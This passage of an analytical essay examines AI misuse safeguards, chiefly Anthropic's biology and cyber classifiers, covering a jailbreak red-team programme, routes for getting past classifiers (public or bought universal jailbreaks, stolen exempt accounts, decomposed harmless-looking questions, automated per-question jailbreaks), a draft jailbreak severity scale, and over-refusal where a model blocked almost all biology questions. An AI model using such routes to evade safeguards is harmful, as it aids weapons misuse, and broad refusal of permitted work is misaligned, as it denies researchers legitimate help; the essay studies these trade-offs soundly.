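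The test was easier for attackers than real misuse in one respect. For most of the programme, the researchers told participants which answers had reached half detail and let them try once more. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real user would usually lack the expertise to tell which answers were that detailed. The feedback in effect gave participants one test result that a novice with a leaked protocol would not have.

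The paper also includes a simple model of what the best attacker's results would mean for a long project, assuming a detailed answer for 60% of steps and partial information for the other 40%. If partial answers were useless, the chance of getting everything needed for a ten-step project would be about 0.6%. But suppose the attacker can repair each partial answer separately, in five tries. Four partial answers would then take 20 tests. With code that runs in a minute, that is 20 minutes, which might barely delay a programmer. With an experiment that takes a week, it is 20 weeks, which might stop a novice in a laboratory.

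### How Anthropic ranks the threats

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the same reasoning to the company's models in use. It focuses on biological threats that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic considers chemical weapons less likely to cause comparable harm because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

Anthropic thinks a non-expert trying to build a biological weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on questions across the field and leave the model's answers accurate and detailed. It worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly or make the model less capable.

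The threat it considers most likely is that someone uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. It lists several less likely routes:

- finding a universal jailbreak privately, or buying one
- misusing the access of a customer who is exempt from the classifiers
- stealing the model, or using a copy that somebody else has stolen
- asking about seemingly harmless topics and applying the answers to a weapon

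The last route resembles the leak that Glukhov and colleagues set out to measure, in which answers that each look acceptable are dangerous in combination. Anthropic thinks this route is unlikely to give significant uplift because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics.

This ranking depends heavily on how long a project is expected to take. Anthropic had earlier predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is at most 9 to 18 days of a 90-day project, so someone who needed continual advice would be without it most of the time. Someone who needed only one session could wait for a suitable day, which would take five to ten days on average if such days came at random at that rate. In February, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against its classifiers since May 2025, but it had been slower than it hoped to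 fix the ones testers found privately.

Anthropic says it can't be confident that short interactions are harmless, because a person might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It expects that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continued advice than from a short interaction, and it would have less confidence in its protections if this were wrong. It says its classifiers also try to block brief requests.

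### What changed after February

In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic disclosed a gap that it had missed in the February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological classifiers had not run on the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had used the models there, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

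A review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their shortness is less reassuring than it seems, because the 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person, and someone can ask for help, try the advice in a laboratory, and start a new conversation when it fails. The absence of suspicious transcripts is better evidence, although it depends on how well the review could detect them.

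The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions the reliance on long interactions more directly. He agrees that sustained help probably raises the risk more, but argues that an attacker may have only one or a few bottlenecks and that a single interaction might remove one. The earlier example of a chain with one very hard step supports his point because a correct answer about that step can save more work than answers about all the others.

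Anthropic was much stricter with Fable 5, which launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. Blocked questions are sent to a less capable model, which has been Opus 5 since Opus 5 was released. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change on August 7 that cut these transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about health, medical care and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, even when they come from ordinary researchers.

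Even after the change, these rules are broader than the aim Anthropic set in May 2025. A single virology question can trigger the classifier, even if it isn't part of a long project. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that skilled misusers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company therefore has more reason to block individual answers from a more capable model, because each answer is more likely to be something the person couldn't get elsewhere.

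### The rules for hacking

Anthropic's cyber rules focus much more on individual findings. In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block. The list includes writing malware or exploits and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. The rules allow Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities that those models can find, because defenders need to find them too, but the classifiers still block many such requests as a margin of safety.

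The same post proposes a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to give companies and governments a common way to describe leaks. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What the assessor scores |
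|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other qualities. The gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been severe. The same behaviour today would be rated level 0 because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

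Unreliable output can also lower the capability gain. If only some of a jailbreak's many results work, and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. But the total from the four axes is a minimum, and an assessor can set the final level higher. One reason to do so is a single very serious result, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Once somebody has confirmed the vulnerability, the false ones that came with it don't matter.

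### One leak, scored twice

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model write 20 candidate exploits for a certain type of flaw, and one of them works. If an expert has to spend an hour examining each one, finding the exploit that works may take up to 20 hours. An assessor might give this jailbreak 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponisation and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 6.

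In the second case, the attacker has a program that tries each candidate on a private computer in about a minute, so it can sort all 20 in about 20 minutes without an expert. The model's answers are as unreliable as before, but the attacker no longer needs expert judgement to use them, so there is little reason to lower the score for capability gain. If that score rises to 3, the total becomes 8, which may be enough to move the jailbreak up a level. The score for weaponisation might also rise if the model can write the checking program itself.

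The draft's wording allows for this difference by lowering the score only when an expert must sort the answers. But an assessor who looked only at the share of bad answers would miss it. Heelan's experiment suggests that automatic checking is the realistic assumption for much offline exploit work. The lower score is more reasonable if the attacker can test the candidates only on a live network, where failures may alert the defenders.

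The scoring order creates another problem. An assessor may give no points for capability gain because the reported answers concern easy vulnerabilities, and never consider whether the same jailbreak would work on hard ones. Anthropic and US officials disagreed on much the same point over Fable 5. Assessors should try the jailbreak on tasks that weaker models can't do before giving a zero. These trials are fairly easy to run in cyber, where software can check the results.

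There doesn't seem to be a published scale like this for biological leaks. If one copied the cyber scale, capability gain would be difficult to measure, because nobody could test 20 leaked protocols overnight. Assessors would have to rely on expert readers or on comparisons with an unguarded model, as Sharma and colleagues did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their main rules on what a model can do, not on how severe a particular leak is. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model needs strong safeguards if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking operations, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

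This contrast fits the evidence on testing. It makes sense to worry about novices where a person has to do the work and interpret the failures, and about automation where software can do both. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason, though, and the thresholds don't establish how serious a partial leak would be once the safeguards are in place.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses nearly the same criterion for both fields: whether the model gives enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Assessors can take the cost of testing into account, since it affects expected harm, but they have to work out how. Both companies revise these documents and may have changed their thresholds since.

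OpenAI has also rewarded people for finding universal jailbreaks. In 2025, it offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got its model to answer all ten questions in a biological test, and $10,000 for doing so with several jailbreaks. The smaller prize covered attacks in which someone makes a new jailbreak whenever the old one fails.

### Attackers who make new jailbreaks as they need them

That kind of attacker is the basis of the main objection to concentrating on universal jailbreaks. An attacker doesn't need one jailbreak that works on every question if they can find a separate one for each question they care about. If each took ten hours to find, forty questions would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, which is a serious burden but possible in a project that lasts many months. A trained person with three questions would need 30 hours.

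AI may reduce that work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated system to attack its own biological classifiers and compared it with people in its bounty programme. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human result in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. An outsider might do worse, because Anthropic can attack its own classifiers without fear of a ban, but the results make it unsafe to assume that new jailbreaks will stay slow to produce.

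Defenders of the current focus have two main replies. The first is that finding a new jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice the user. How much this helps depends on whether the company monitors for failed attempts. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. It now aims to automate investigations of coordinated attacks by January 2027, starting with cyber.

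The other reply is that a novice may not know when a jailbreak has worked, because a full and confident answer can still be wrong. Ten jailbreaks may leave the novice with ten conflicting answers and no quick way to choose among them. This reply is good for laboratory work by beginners, weaker against a trained biologist, who can reject some of the answers by reading them, and poor for exploit code, which the attacker can test by running it. Zhu and colleagues also found that strong models lose little accuracy under jailbreaks, which weakens the reply further.

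The focus on universal jailbreaks is therefore most reasonable for novices in biology, the case Anthropic originally designed it for. For trained attackers, a better measure would be how many of the hardest questions one person can get answered using any combination of jailbreaks, and how long that takes. Sharma and colleagues came close to this by adding up each participant's successes across all of that participant's reports.

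### Which rules the evidence supports

The evidence supports blocking single cyber findings when other available models can't produce them. An attacker can often confirm such a finding privately and then use it, even if it came with a lot of useless output. There is much less reason to block findings that weaker models can reproduce, because an attacker can get those elsewhere with little more than a few extra tests. Anthropic's distinction between these two kinds of finding is sound in principle, but it needs frequent updating because the other models keep improving.

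Tolerating leaks of single biological facts is reasonable when the facts are commonly available, since they give almost no uplift. It is much harder to justify when a single answer is hard to find and resolves a failure. In the Active Site trial, one correct answer about materials could have saved some novices weeks. Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of facts covers only commonly available ones, but its exclusion of non-universal jailbreaks applies even when the information they reveal is hard to find.

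Developers can also make a model less accurate on dangerous subjects. Anthropic reported in February that it had removed some training data to lower Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities, which also lowered some of its scores in biology. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge will probably keep failing on the same questions, so asking again or finding a better jailbreak won't help much, whereas it might fix errors that a jailbreak causes. Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attacker who had the model itself might restore the knowledge with further training.

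Lowering a model's accuracy protects best against people who can run only a few tests, though in the earlier comparison it made some difference even to someone who could run a hundred. It is therefore better suited to biology and chemistry than to cyber. Removing cyber knowledge would also be difficult without making a model worse at ordinary programming, because finding and fixing bugs takes much the same skill as exploiting them.

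Sending a blocked question to a weaker model has a similar effect, and the user can see that it has happened. An honest researcher can then check the answer or look elsewhere, so this is better than giving plausible wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues thought might deter misusers.

### What legitimate users pay

The first classifiers, a prototype that the researchers paid people to attack, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which made them unusable as a product. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

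Even a low false-positive rate can affect many honest people, because very few users are dangerous. Suppose that ten of every million conversations are harmful and the classifiers catch all ten. At a rate of 0.38%, they would also block about 3,800 harmless conversations, or 380 for each harmful one. That may be justified to prevent a pandemic, but it is harder to justify when anyone could get a similar answer from another model.

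The rules also burden some users more than others. Most people never ask about virology, but a virologist may ask about it regularly. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of that work closely resembles misuse. For example, developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that causes the disease they want to prevent.

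Slow testing makes these restrictions more effective against misusers but also more burdensome for honest researchers. A mistake in the weaker model's answer may set a programmer back a few minutes and a biologist a month. If better advice would prevent one failure in every five experiments, ten legitimate laboratories that each run one experiment a month would lose about two months of work every month without it.

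Cybersecurity defenders can often confirm a flaw by making the software crash, but they may need a working exploit to find out how serious it is. Anthropic's block on exploits therefore removes a quick test that defenders use to decide what to fix first. Anthropic lists authorised security testing among the activities it expects to block in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

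Vetted access can reduce all of these drawbacks. In February, one large life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's biological classifiers. Apart from those for government users with security clearance, most other exemptions covered only a few hundred people in total. Anthropic now also has a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards. But checking people takes time, and small laboratories may find it harder to prove they can be trusted. Each exemption also gives attackers another account to steal, which Anthropic includes in its list of threats.
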